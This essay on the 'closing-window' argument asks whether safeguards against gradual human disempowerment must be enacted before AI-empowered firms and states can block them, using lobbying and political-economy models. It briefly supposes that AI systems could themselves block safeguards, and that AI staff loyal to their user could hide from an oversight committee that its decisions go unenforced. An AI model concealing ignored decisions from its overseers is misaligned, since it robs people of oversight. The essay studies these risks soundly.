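# Whether Safeguards for Human Influence Must Be Enacted Before AI-Empowered Actors Can Block Them

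## What the closing-window argument claims

The closing-window argument claims that people can pass laws to protect their influence over the economy and the state only while they have the political leverage to do so. Leverage here means whatever ordinary people can use to pass a law and keep it in force, such as votes, work, taxes, protest and refusal to cooperate. Advanced AI may shrink that leverage by giving firms and governments money, persuasive power and economic weight, so that they depend less on everyone else. If so, the protections have to be enacted before power shifts, because a society that waits for clear proof of harm may no longer be able to enact them.

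### Gradual disempowerment

The argument grew out of an idea that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors published in January 2025 under the name "gradual disempowerment". They presented it at a leading machine learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They describe people losing influence as AI takes over one role after another in the economy, government and culture because it does the work better or more cheaply, and anyone who keeps human workers loses to competitors who don't. Most other accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden event, such as a system escaping its makers' control. In gradual disempowerment, the AI systems may do exactly what their owners tell them.

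The paper bases its explanation on two ways people keep large institutions working in their favour. Explicit control is deliberate, such as voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit control exists because institutions need people to function. An army needs soldiers who will follow orders; a company needs staff, who could leave; and a treasury needs workers who earn taxable wages. Nobody designed implicit control, and few people notice it because no society has ever been without it.

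*Liberty by Design* (2025), a short book on democracy and AI by the software engineer Jordan Fisher, lists about thirty such implicit checks. For example, employees blow the whistle, conspiracies fall apart as they grow, and soldiers rarely fire on their own civilians. Fisher also cites the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 declined to act on apparent signs of nuclear war. Fisher worries that nobody in an automated institution would be in a position to do any of this, so whoever gives the instructions would hold the power.

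David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries mainly because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth. Other writers use the term "intelligence curse" for the reverse case, in which the powerful stop needing people and stop investing in them. Duvenaud's account of modern history is sweeping, and Duvenaud, a computer scientist, admits to being an amateur in the subject. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, though sympathetic to the argument, doubts in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that taxes matter so much, and puts more weight on the threat of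 strikes, rebellion or people not turning up to work.

Job losses can affect law through a feedback loop. A company that replaces workers with AI earns more, which gives it a reason to seek rules that let it replace still more of them and more money to influence politicians and public opinion. If it gets those rules, its profits rise again, while the people who lost their wages can no longer threaten to withhold their work. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, citizens might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but the same loop gives companies more influence over the state. The closing-window argument accepts this account and recommends that citizens use the state to enact safeguards before companies can block them.

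### What people would have to enact

The argument concerns structural safeguards, which are laws or institutions that protect people's continuing influence over the economy or the state. A rule that a company must test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it is a different kind of law, because it concerns product safety and could work perfectly even while people lost that influence.

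One example is a limit on the assets that AI systems may own, which Kulveit and colleagues propose along with limits on AI participation in markets. It is meant to keep wealth, and the influence wealth buys, from accumulating outside human control. Mowshowitz expects widespread evasion of such a rule. An AI system could pay a person to hold assets in its place, many people would agree, and a country that enforced the rule strictly would lose business to one that did not.

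Public stakes in AI wealth would give people an income that does not depend on having a job. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would move 50% of the equity in the largest AI companies into public hands. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the AI platform of a Michigan campaign, backs the bill and wants to go further. But how well a public fund serves the public depends on the government that runs it. Duvenaud expects that people who live on state payments would have to spend their political energy fighting one another for larger shares.

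Other safeguards keep people in government. A law could reserve certain posts, such as judge or military commander, for human beings, or require a human official to approve certain decisions. This would preserve some of the refusals on Fisher's list, but fewer if the official cannot follow what the AI is doing and knows that slowing it down is likely to get them replaced. Mowshowitz makes this objection to human oversight generally. Campaign finance rules would limit the influence of money on policy, which is one step in the feedback loop. Fisher also wants Congress to have as much computing power for its own AI as the executive branch has, so that legislators can inspect what an automated administration does.

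Kulveit and colleagues treat limits on AI influence as mostly stopgaps, and they write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### The argument in five premises

Proponents of the closing-window argument rarely set it out step by step. The full argument needs five premises. In these premises, an "AI-empowered actor" is a firm, a state or an AI system whose political power comes largely from advanced AI.

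1. Enacting structural safeguards takes political leverage.
2. AI-empowered actors will have reason to oppose those safeguards.
3. The power of AI-empowered actors grows relative to the power of citizens.
4. Safeguards, once enacted, outlast the loss of the leverage that produced them.
5. People can design adequate safeguards now.

If all five premises hold, citizens should enact structural safeguards early. Each premise could be false, and different evidence would count against each.

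**Leverage.** The premise that safeguards take leverage would be false if powerful groups regularly gave lasting protections to people who could not press for them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a March 2025 paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes one way that could happen. Suppose two rivals do not know which of them will win a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Each may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the future's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. This follows whenever extra resources matter less the more one already has. If a rival values a share *s* at √*s*, for instance, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth only 0.2. Both therefore have a selfish reason to sign a binding agreement to share. Once one of them has won, the winner would only lose by sharing and no longer has that reason.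 Such an agreement would need no popular leverage, but the rivals would have to sign it before either had won, so this exception to the premise also supports acting early.

Fisher expects companies to lobby against anything that slows automation and to argue that their survival depends on it, which may well be true in a global market. Duvenaud goes further, expecting growth-oriented companies and governments to come to regard people with claims on their output as meddlesome parasites. If AI companies or governments accepted binding limits on their own power at a real sacrifice, that would be evidence against these predictions. Public statements of support are weak evidence because they are easy to make. A rule that binds every competitor equally may also hurt each of them less than it seems to.

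**Relative power.** The economic case for this premise is that automation increases inequality by default when it moves income from labour to capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) observes that labour is naturally spread across the population, because nobody can accumulate brains, whereas a small part of the population holds most of the capital and an even smaller part owns AI services. It would count against the premise if the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) held steady through widespread automation, or if ownership of AI companies were broad.

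The argument's premise is about actual power, which comes from money, organisation or force. Actual power can differ greatly from formal power, the power that law assigns, even when elections take place on schedule. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that discusses companies run by AI systems and the resources such companies would accumulate, responds to the fear of disempowerment by saying that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is correct about formal power, but it does not show that humans will keep actual power.

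A better objection is that citizens will have AI as well. Systems that faithfully served ordinary people could warn them about what they were losing and help them organise, and Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. He doubts it will be enough, because people often fail to coordinate against dangers they can all see, and a government may not tolerate AI that is very good at organising protests against it. He thinks the state will probably have full-strength systems while civilians have deliberately weakened ones. One of the more useful things to watch is therefore which political activities citizens' AI systems are allowed to help with.

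The closing-window argument assumes that laws passed early will last. Its proponents hold that economic power overwhelms formal power when citizens try to pass a law late, but they tend not to address why those with economic power would obey a law passed early. The argument requires that keeping a law take much less leverage than winning it. This is sometimes the case. Forethought notes that the last significant international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly sixty years effectively unchanged, though few countries have yet had much to gain by breaking it. A harder test would be protections whose beneficiaries later lost their economic importance. If those protections usually lapsed, the case for acting early would lose most of its force. Fisher partly concedes the point, calling new laws necessary but not sufficient without new means of oversight and enforcement.

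**Design.** This may be the weakest premise at present. Duvenaud helped run a conference on whether any good stable arrangement exists for a world with human-level AI, and afterward reported "no slam dunks". 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a short profile of the problem, also finds it unclear which interventions would be best. But the premise requires only a partial safeguard that preserves enough leverage for people to fix its faults later. The premise would be false if capable AI could easily get around every safeguard specific enough to enact today.

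### Who does the blocking, and how

"AI-empowered actors" covers firms, states and AI systems, which would obstruct a safeguard in different ways. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI systems as a holder of power alongside the state and private enterprise. It lists the means companies can use against governments: lobbying, donations, regulatory capture (bending a regulator to serve the industry it oversees) and ownership of infrastructure such as cloud computing. Owning infrastructure gives a company influence even without lobbying, because a government that runs on the company's servers already has a reason to avoid conflict with it.

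States make the laws, so their resistance can look like ordinary administration. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that even a well-meaning government may expand its use of AI before protections exist, because the gains in capacity come quickly while protections need statutes, independent staff and money. The paper models a government's vulnerability to abuse as

μ = μ₀(*r*) + η(*r*)·*x*·*s*

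where *r* stands for the safeguards in force, *x* for how widely the government has deployed AI and *s* for how far it has standardised its procedures. With *r* fixed, η is fixed too, but vulnerability still climbs as *x* and *s* grow. Nobody has to weaken a safeguard for the danger to increase. The formula is an assumption and not a measurement, but it makes clear why a protection that was adequate for a small programme may be inadequate for a large one. A later government, with worse intentions, inherits the whole apparatus.

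The most speculative part of the argument is the claim that AI systems would themselves block safeguards. The economist Tyler Cowen, replying to the gradual disempowerment paper, assumed that people will own AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz answers that many owners will deliberately let their systems run on their own, because closely supervised systems will lose to unsupervised ones. If Cowen is right, AI systems would not be blockers themselves, but the argument can still rest on the companies and governments that use them.

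How a safeguard is blocked matters at least as much as who blocks it. An opponent can prevent a safeguard from passing, weaken its enforcement, or repeal it. Prevention is usually the easiest, because changing the law requires a majority. Repeal requires a majority too, and the public can see it happening. Weak enforcement is harder to notice. Fisher gives the example of a committee that oversees a powerful AI system. Today its decisions take effect because human staff carry them out and tell the committee when someone is ignoring them. If the staff are AI systems loyal to their user, the committee might never find out that its decisions are being ignored. Acting early helps directly against prevention but does nothing in itself against weak enforcement or repeal, so an early law that is easy to weaken or repeal may achieve very little.

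### Harder later, or impossible later

The timing claim has a weak version, that safeguards become harder to enact the longer people wait, and a strong version, that after some point people cannot enact them at all. Its advocates often shift between the two. Fisher makes both claims together, writing that resistance will be "increasingly hard" the later it starts and that citizens who wait until strong AI has arrived may have no power left to fix things. Elsewhere in the book he warns that it "may prove impossible" to control an automated government unless equally powerful controls are already in place. He compares this to Rome, which he says should not have given Caesar an army before it was confident it could govern him.

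Forethought also makes the strong claim, about limits on any small group's power within a country. It argues that almost everyone might agree to such limits today, but that once it is clear who stands to gain from AI, those people will defend their position and "it will be too late for those restrictions". Forethought is more selective than Fisher, however, and says that some other problems can safely wait until better AI can help with them. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, also makes the strong claim when it speaks of a "final window of choice" before AI becomes fully entangled with society.

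Let *L*(*t*) be the leverage that citizens have at time *t*, and *B*(*t*) the leverage they would need to overcome opposition to a safeguard. They can enact the safeguard as long as *L*(*t*) ≥ *B*(*t*). In the weak version of the argument, the margin *L* − *B* shrinks over time, while in the strong version it falls below zero and stays there. The margin can shrink for decades without reaching zero, so evidence that AI companies are gaining political influence supports the weak version but does not establish the strong one.

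The margin also does not have to shrink steadily. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* says that governments often develop protections only after a visible failure or scandal, when public leverage jumps. Mass unemployment could have a similar effect for a while. Duvenaud expects people without jobs to become something like full-time activists, though he thinks this would give governments one more reason to sideline them. In Fisher's own example, reform succeeded late. Standard Oil controlled 90% of American refineries and held sway over state legislatures before antitrust law broke it up. The parallel is imperfect because the American economy of that time could not run without its workers.

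The strong version is true only if every one of these openings closes and stays closed. That is possible, and Mowshowitz thinks it is meaningful to speak of a point of no return, though he allows that the loss is probably at least partly a continuum. But nobody has specified an observation that would show the point is near. Fisher writes that there is not enough time whether strong AI is two years away or ten, which makes his warning hard to test against events. Someone who accepts only the weak version should weigh the growing drawbacks of delay against the chance of writing better laws with more knowledge. Accepting the strong version means facing a deadline of unknown date, which is a reason to prefer a flawed safeguard now to a good one that may never pass.

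## How economic power blocks reform: the political economy models

The closing-window argument assumes that AI-empowered actors will oppose structural safeguards and will often win. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of contest since the 1960s, mostly through tariffs, land and railways. Their models show how a few firms or families can defeat a majority that has the vote, and when the majority should win. Evidence on real lobbying suggests that the rich do less well from it than most people expect.

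### Small groups with large stakes

Everyone in a group benefits from a favourable law, whether or not they helped to win it. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that each member therefore has a reason to let the others do the work. That reason is weak in a group of five companies, because a company that gets a fifth of the benefit may find it worth paying for the whole campaign alone. But if the benefit is spread across a hundred million citizens, hardly anyone's share would cover a train ticket to the capital. Olson concluded that large groups usually organise only if they can compel people to join, as some trade unions have done, or offer members something that outsiders don't get.

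Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), formally model this logic as a contest between a small elite and a large body of workers over a country's labour laws. Suppose there are 1,000 workers, who can each produce goods worth 1, and an elite of 10. With competitive wages, each worker earns 1 and the elite earns nothing. If the elite controls the law, it can hold wages down. Say this wastes a tenth of output and leaves the workers 60% of the rest. Each worker then earns 0.54, a loss of 0.46, while each member of the elite gains 36. The country as a whole is poorer by 100, but each member of the elite has nearly eighty times as much at stake as each worker. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that when workers outnumber the elite by enough, only the elite spends anything on political influence. The workers have to rely on the vote and on occasional,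 unpredictable collective action.

AI seems likely to make stakes more lopsided. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. A safeguard that cut AI companies' profits would therefore cost a small number of people a great deal. But its benefits to each citizen might not be small, since someone about to lose a livelihood has far more at stake than a shopper paying slightly more for sugar because of a tariff. Olson's free-rider problem would remain, but the gap in motivation would be narrower than in the usual examples.

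### Buying the defeat of a safeguard

Olson explains who organises. The standard model of what organised groups then get from politicians comes from the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, in *Protection For Sale* (1992), which a journal published in 1994. In the model, each lobby tells the government how much it will contribute for every possible trade policy, and the government picks the policy that gives it the most of

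*G* = *C* + *aW*

where *C* is the total of political contributions, *W* is the welfare of the whole population in money terms, and *a* is the value politicians put on a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. If *a* is 4, they will give up $4 of contributions to avoid $1 of harm to the public.

The same formula applies to a safeguard that a government either enacts or drops. Suppose it would be worth *b* to the public and would cost the AI industry *k*. Because *W* includes the industry's owners, enacting the safeguard raises welfare by *b* − *k*, and politicians will want at least *a*(*b* − *k*) to drop it. The industry will pay up to *k*. It can therefore defeat the safeguard if *k* ≥ *a*(*b* − *k*), which is the same as

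*k* ≥ *b* × *a*/(1 + *a*)

Suppose *a* = 4 and a safeguard has a public benefit of $10 billion but costs the industry a tenth of its profits. When profits are $40 billion, the industry would pay up to $4 billion to block the safeguard, but politicians would want $24 billion to drop it, so it passes. At profits of $70 billion, the industry would pay up to $7 billion and politicians would want $12 billion, so it still passes. At $85 billion, the industry would pay up to $8.5 billion and politicians would want only $6 billion, so the safeguard is blocked. The industry can block it once profits exceed $80 billion, because higher profits raise what the industry is willing to pay and lower the net benefit that politicians give up.

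The safeguard becomes harder to enact over time in this example because the public benefit stays fixed while the industry's cost grows. If the benefit doubles whenever the cost doubles, the industry gets no closer to blocking the safeguard. A safeguard against concentrated power may well become more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. In this model, rising profits make a safeguard harder to enact only if its cost to the industry grows faster than its value to everyone else.

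How large is *a* in practice? Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi (1999), in an empirical paper also called *Protection for Sale*, estimated it from American trade barriers in 1983. In the model, an industry's tariff *t* satisfies

*t*/(1 + *t*) = [(*I* − *s*)/(*a* + *s*)] × (*z*/*e*)

Here *I* is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if not, *s* is the share of the population that some lobby represents, *z* is domestic output divided by imports, and *e* measures how strongly imports respond to price. Goldberg and Maggi used data on 107 manufacturing sectors. They measured protection by the share of products facing non-tariff barriers, because governments negotiate tariffs jointly. As the model predicts, protection rose with imports in industries without a lobby. The model predicts the opposite for industries with a lobby, but they found only weak evidence of this.

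To their surprise, the government they inferred put a weight of about 0.98 on public welfare and only 0.02 on contributions. An earlier working-paper version put the weight on welfare at 50 to 88 times the weight on contributions. With weights like these, the industry in the example could defeat the safeguard only if its own loss was at least 98% of the public benefit, which would make the safeguard barely worth having at best.

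Goldberg and Maggi got this result because American trade barriers were low. The average sector had barriers on only 13% of its products, and the model can explain so little protection only if politicians care a great deal about welfare. Yeongkwan Song (2008), in another paper titled *Protection for Sale*, objects that Grossman and Helpman give lobbies full control of the agenda and ignore how trade policy passes through the executive and Congress. If real lobbies have less bargaining power, barriers could be low even under politicians who care much less about welfare.

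A high *a* also does not protect a pure transfer. Suppose a safeguard takes $10 billion from AI shareholders and gives it to everyone else. Then *b* equals *k*, total welfare stays the same, and politicians in the model lose nothing by dropping the plan, so the industry can defeat it with a token payment, however large *a* is. Senator Sanders's bill on public ownership of AI companies is close to this case. Real politicians may value a dollar more when it goes to someone poor, or may simply notice that the recipients vote, and either would raise the payment the industry has to make. Organising the public into lobbies would also help. Goldberg and Maggi note that if every industry had a lobby and every citizen belonged to one, the lobbies' combined interest would match the public's, and the government would choose free trade.

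In the model, the industry can also win without paying anyone. *W* includes AI profits, so even an incorruptible government would drop a safeguard once it costs the industry more than it is worth to everyone else. If the industry made up half the economy, most rules restricting it would cost it that much. The problem then is that *W* measures the public interest in dollars, which leaves out whatever people lose when they lose political influence.

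### When the powerful block change

Grossman and Helpman's lobbies seek income. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the fear of losing power is a stronger motive. They ask why some nineteenth-century rulers opposed industrialisation, which would have given them more to tax. Germany's industrial output per person rose from 8 in 1800 to 85 in 1913 on one index, while Russia's rose only from 6 to 20. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that the Austro-Hungarian state had come to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution".

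Acemoglu and Robinson call this motive the political replacement effect. In their model, a ruler decides whether to allow a new technology or institution that would multiply the country's output by α. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler. Allowing the change makes people richer and more content, but it also creates turbulence and enriches rivals. Let *m* stand for the ruler's advantage over challengers and γ for how much larger that advantage is when nothing changes. The ruler stays in power with probability ½ + *m* after allowing the change and ½ + γ*m* − (α − 1) after blocking it, as long as these lie between 0 and 1. Comparing expected income in the two cases, the ruler blocks the change when

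γ > α + 1.5(α − 1)/*m*

The table shows this calculation for a change that raises output by 10% (α = 1.1) and would halve the ruler's advantage (γ = 2).

| Ruler's advantage (*m*) | Chance of survival after allowing the change | Chance of survival after blocking it | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (fierce competition) | 55% | 50% | Allow |
| 0.25 (partly secure) | 75% | 90% | Block |
| 0.50 (fully secure) | 100% | 100% | Allow |

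A ruler with strong competitors has to allow reform to avoid disappointing citizens, and a fully secure ruler can allow it and collect the extra income without risk. Only a ruler in between has power to lose and a chance of keeping it by blocking reform. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why the secure landed aristocracies of Britain and Germany let industry grow, while the insecure monarchies of Russia and Austria-Hungary held it back. British landowners supported industrialisation even though it hurt land values, which suggests that power mattered more to them than rent. In the model, large incomes from holding office make blocking more likely, and foreign threats can make it less likely. Russia, for example, changed course after losing the Crimean War. The history fits the model well, but Acemoglu and Robinson judge after the fact how secure each ruling class was, so the history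 illustrates the model more than it tests it.

Whether this result weakens the strong version of the closing-window argument depends on α, which measures how much the change raises output. If resistance is greatest among the half-secure, AI-empowered actors might fight safeguards hardest during their rise and relax once they have won. But the secure ruler accepts change because it brings in more money and poses no danger, whereas a structural safeguard is supposed to limit its target's power and need not raise anyone's income. If α is 1, so that the change brings no gain in output, the condition becomes γ > 1, and every ruler who can still lose power will block any change that weakens them, even one who faces fierce competition. A fully secure ruler is indifferent, and would refuse a safeguard that left them any worse off. Secure AI companies might therefore accept generous welfare payments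 that kept the public content, but they would have no reason to accept a law that could remove them from their position.

### Why the two sides cannot just make a deal

Suppose automation would raise national income by $100 billion and cost workers $30 billion. A company could pay the workers $40 billion to accept it, and everyone would be better off. This illustrates the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase: if bargaining is cheap and agreements are binding, people will bargain their way to the efficient outcome, whoever starts with the legal rights. Under a political Coase theorem, societies would always choose the policies that made them richest, and the winners would compensate the losers.

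Acemoglu's *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) explains why this fails. Two companies can rely on a contract because a court will enforce it, but nobody stands above the state to enforce a bargain about who will control it. In the example, the workers have to accept automation before the money arrives. Once the company no longer needs them and has more influence over the law than they do, it can stop paying. The reverse bargain, in which AI companies give up some control in return for compensation, also fails. A later legislature could cancel the compensation, and the companies would have given up the power they needed to object. Acemoglu and Robinson rely on the same point in their account of industrialisation, where nobody could credibly promise to look after an aristocracy that had let itself be replaced.

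A laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, supports this explanation. When participants had more ways to make commitments, they reached better outcomes for the group. This held even when only some participants could make commitments and when committing meant giving political power to someone else.

Of the models in this section, the commitment problem model best supports the closing-window argument. A promise to share future AI income is most credible while the people receiving it can still punish a breach, by striking or by voting the government out. The model also suggests asking for shares that people own now rather than promises of later payments, because ownership depends less on the continued goodwill of a company or government. But ownership still depends on courts and police to enforce it. Early safeguards are therefore urgent, but they may not last if people later lose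 the power to punish a breach.

### How elites respond to losing formal power

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* examines what happens after citizens win. Acemoglu and Robinson begin with the American South. The Civil War ended slavery and former slaves gained the vote, yet large plantations and badly paid, tightly controlled labour survived into the twentieth century. Landowners made up for their lost formal power with actual power, through limits on workers' movement, disenfranchisement, intimidation and lynching.

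In the model, democracy gives citizens a fixed political advantage, *h*. The elite can offset it by spending more on bribes, party machines or armed force. If there are *M* members of the elite, and each unit they spend buys φ units of power, then each member spends an extra

*h*/(φ*M*)

under democracy. With *h* = 20, φ = 2 and *M* = 10, that comes to 1 unit each. Together they buy exactly 20 units of power, and the elite gets its way as often as it did before. Acemoglu and Robinson call this invariance. It follows from the elite's incentives. What the elite gains by winning is the same under either system, so its members keep spending until they have restored their old odds.

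Full invariance requires strong assumptions. The elite's money must be as effective in a democracy as in a dictatorship, and each additional unit of influence must cost the same as the last. If democracy makes influence harder to buy, the elite recovers only part of what it lost. Partial offset is the more robust prediction, and it is enough to show that a law's text is a poor guide to its effect.

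A moderate reform can even backfire. In the invariance case, raising *h* a little means the elite loses more under democracy, so it spends enough on escaping it that its chance of control rises. If *h* is large enough, the elite may give up, and democracy can become permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson add that reforms work better in combination. A country that widens the franchise can also lower φ by making influence harder to buy, or reduce what the elite gains from control. For AI, this favours combining campaign finance rules, which would reduce what money can buy, with broad ownership of AI companies, which would reduce what their main shareholders gain from controlling policy. Either reform alone would leave the elite with both a motive and a means to undo it.

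The paper also considers constitutions that are harder to change than economic policy. The result can be a "captured democracy", in which elections continue for a long time but the elite still sets the economic rules. Under some assumptions, the elite sets them more often than it would in a dictatorship, because it also wants to end democracy and so spends more on gaining power. A safeguard that protects only the form of popular government could likewise leave an elite in control of economic policy.

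The elite in this model has a fixed membership and a fixed source of income. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), by the University of Chicago economist Luigi Zingales, instead describes a loop in which money buys political power and political power makes more money. Zingales calls this the Medici vicious circle, after the Florentine banking family. A summary on ProMarket, a blog he co-edits, explains why competition prevents it. A small firm in a competitive market would pay the full cost of lobbying for a favourable rule but get only a small share of the benefit, and it has no excess profit to spend. A firm that dominates its market has both the motive and the money to lobby. The feedback loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe for AI is a version of this circle in which AI could also take away workers' ability to push back.

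### What political money buys in practice

In the 1970s, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies don't spend enormous sums on political influence if it is so valuable. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder took up the question in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 2000, when the federal government was spending roughly $2 trillion a year. If the campaign money had bought policy, it would have been one of the best investments in the world, and investors would have put in more.

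The three authors found that most of the money came from individuals. They also reviewed about forty studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against the donors' position. Their own analysis found little effect once they accounted for legislators' existing views and districts. They concluded that people give mostly because they care about the outcome and enjoy taking part, the same reasons they join in politics. This fits Goldberg and Maggi's low weight on contributions.

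Low spending does not prove that an industry has little influence. In the safeguard example, the amount the industry must spend to win falls toward zero as its loss approaches the public benefit, so an industry in a strong position would spend very little. A company can also get its way by threatening to move its data centres abroad, which costs nothing unless it has to carry out the threat. These explanations are plausible but hard to test, because they predict the same low spending as if money did not matter. The study also predates the 2010 court decisions that opened the way for super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

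Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues looked at lobbying more broadly in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They took a random sample of 98 federal lobbying issues, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed the issues for four years. The side with more money, staff and connections won only slightly more often than the other. One reason is that large companies often faced other large companies, and citizen groups often had wealthy allies.

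The strongest pattern in the study was the advantage of the status quo. After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten issues. Someone who wants a new law has to get it onto Congress's crowded agenda and then win at every stage, while an opponent needs to stop it only once. The study qualifies its results on money by noting that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, including those the rich won. If wealthy groups have mostly got what they wanted, they will spend their time defending it, and a study of current fights will find that their resources bring about little change.

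Passing a safeguard shifts the status quo advantage from its opponents to its supporters. Before it passes, AI companies only have to block it. Afterwards, they have to get repeal onto the agenda, hold a coalition together and win at every stage, while the safeguard's supporters have to stop them only once. This status quo advantage is the best empirical support in the lobbying literature for the premise that keeping a law takes less leverage than winning it.

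The status quo advantage may still be too small to protect a safeguard over the decades the argument covers. If policy changed on four in ten contested issues over four years, a safeguard that opponents attacked continuously at those odds would have a 60% chance of surviving the first four years and about an 8% chance of surviving twenty (0.6⁵). This estimate is too pessimistic, because many changes are not repeals and opponents rarely attack without a break, but it shows how a safeguard can have a strong advantage in any one Congress and still be repealed eventually. The status quo advantage also does not protect against weak enforcement, because opponents again benefit from inaction.

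### Putting AI into the models

These models were developed with tariffs, plantations and railways in mind, so applying them to AI means asking which of their variables AI would change. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of persistence, the elite's chance of control rises with what it stands to gain and with how much power its money buys, and it falls as the elite gets larger. AI could shift all three in the elite's favour by increasing profits, making lobbying and persuasion more effective, and concentrating ownership. The elite also does better when it is more patient, because it treats political influence as an investment that pays off later. Investors who buy AI shares for profits they expect decades from now are patient in this sense.

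In the model, the elite gets rich by holding down wages. A company that needs no workers has little to gain from that, so the contest would shift to taxes and ownership. Acemoglu and Robinson allow for this by noting that the institutions citizens prefer could be redistributive. It is less clear that a single measure of power bought with money can describe AI companies at all. *The Digital Gorilla* separates economic power from power over knowledge, public narratives, authority and physical force. A company whose AI answers the public's questions may gain influence over what people believe without paying for any lobbying.

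Recent economic work on AI concentrates on which policies would help if governments adopted them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares basic incomes, public shareholdings and many kinds of tax, using a framework that specifies the technology but leaves markets and preferences open. Its main result is that once AI can do all essential work, physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots, will be the scarcest input, and its owners' share of income will rise toward 100%. Only policies aimed at that ownership, or at the income from it, will then reduce inequality much. The political difficulty is that these policies take from a small group with a great deal to lose, and they are close to pure transfers, which Grossman and Helpman's model suggests are the easiest to defeat.

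In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik consider cases in which governments cannot, for political reasons, cap an AI monopolist's prices or tax away all its profits. They ask whether a partial tax on those profits could compensate the workers whom AI displaces. Early on it could not, because the workers' losses grow faster than the monopolist's profits, so the government would also have to tax the well-paid workers who build AI. Later, profits grow large enough for the profit tax to cover the compensation alone. The economic case for the tax therefore gets stronger over time, but so does the monopolist's ability to fight it, which Jackson and Kanik do not model. A government could enact the tax early, at a rate that rises automatically with profits, so that the industry would later have to win a repeal instead of just blocking a new law.

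Their model also complicates Zingales's case for competition. A monopolist charges more for AI, so companies adopt it more slowly, fewer workers lose out and wages stay more equal than they would under competition. Breaking up the monopoly would reduce the profits available for politics but displace workers faster, and they would lose the leverage that comes from being needed. But Jackson and Kanik find that when governments compensate displaced workers, the people who build AI are always better off after tax if the government restores competition, and their gain grows as AI improves. These people are well-paid specialists whom the companies still need. By Olson's reasoning, they would be much easier to organise against a monopolist than the general public because there are far fewer of them.

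## How citizens lose bargaining power when they are needed less

An industry can block a safeguard because it has grown stronger or because its opponents have grown weaker. Citizens get most of their leverage from being able to withhold something that employers or governments want, such as work, taxes or obedience. If AI supplies the same thing, the threat to withhold it stops working, even if AI companies never lobby.

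### What citizens can withhold

Strikes will probably lose their force first. Even AI that can't replace workers permanently can break a strike by keeping the company running until the strikers' savings run out, so workers can lose bargaining power while they still have jobs. Office staff are the most exposed because their work already happens on computers. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about an economy that no longer needs ordinary people, Drago and Laine (2025) expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff before they fire many people, and expect robots to take longer. Strikes by nurses, electricians and dockworkers should therefore stay effective for longer.

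AI may next replace officials who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human officials use their own judgement in applying even rigid laws. A government that buys software to handle applications and penalties more cheaply can remove that judgement one office at a time, even if nobody intends to weaken a check on power. Judges and senior officials would probably be replaced later, because laws generally assume that a person holds the post.

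Taxpayers' leverage should take longer to disappear. AI would first have to earn much of the country's income, and the government would have to find a way to tax it. A government that lost revenue from wages before it could tax AI profits would be short of money and would need its remaining taxpayers more. Drago and Laine note that taxes on companies made up only 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. It is unclear how much leverage taxpayers have. Historians have argued that early modern rulers in England and France faced demands for representation when they tried to raise taxes. But *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, who found that heavy taxation in that region had caused revolts without creating pressure for democracy.

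To replace soldiers and police, AI would have to do physical work, including making arrests and firing on crowds. That takes large numbers of cheap, reliable robots or drones, so it will probably come later than office automation. But a government does not have to replace its whole army. If it can use AI surveillance to direct a small loyal force, it matters less whether everyone else obeys.

A revolt is most likely to succeed when soldiers stand aside and strikes halt the economy, so it depends on the other kinds of leverage. It also depends on people organising without getting caught. Kulveit and colleagues think that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put real pressure on the government. Surveillance could therefore end the threat of revolt well before robots replaced soldiers.

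AI could replace workers, soldiers and officials by doing their jobs, but taking away the vote would require someone to cancel elections, rig them or make their results matter less. Citizens will therefore probably keep the formal right to vote after they lose their other sources of bargaining power. In practice, however, the vote depends on those other sources. A government that ignores an election risks officials publishing the true count, soldiers refusing to deploy and workers going on strike. If the government no longer needs these people, election results will matter only as long as those in power choose to respect them.

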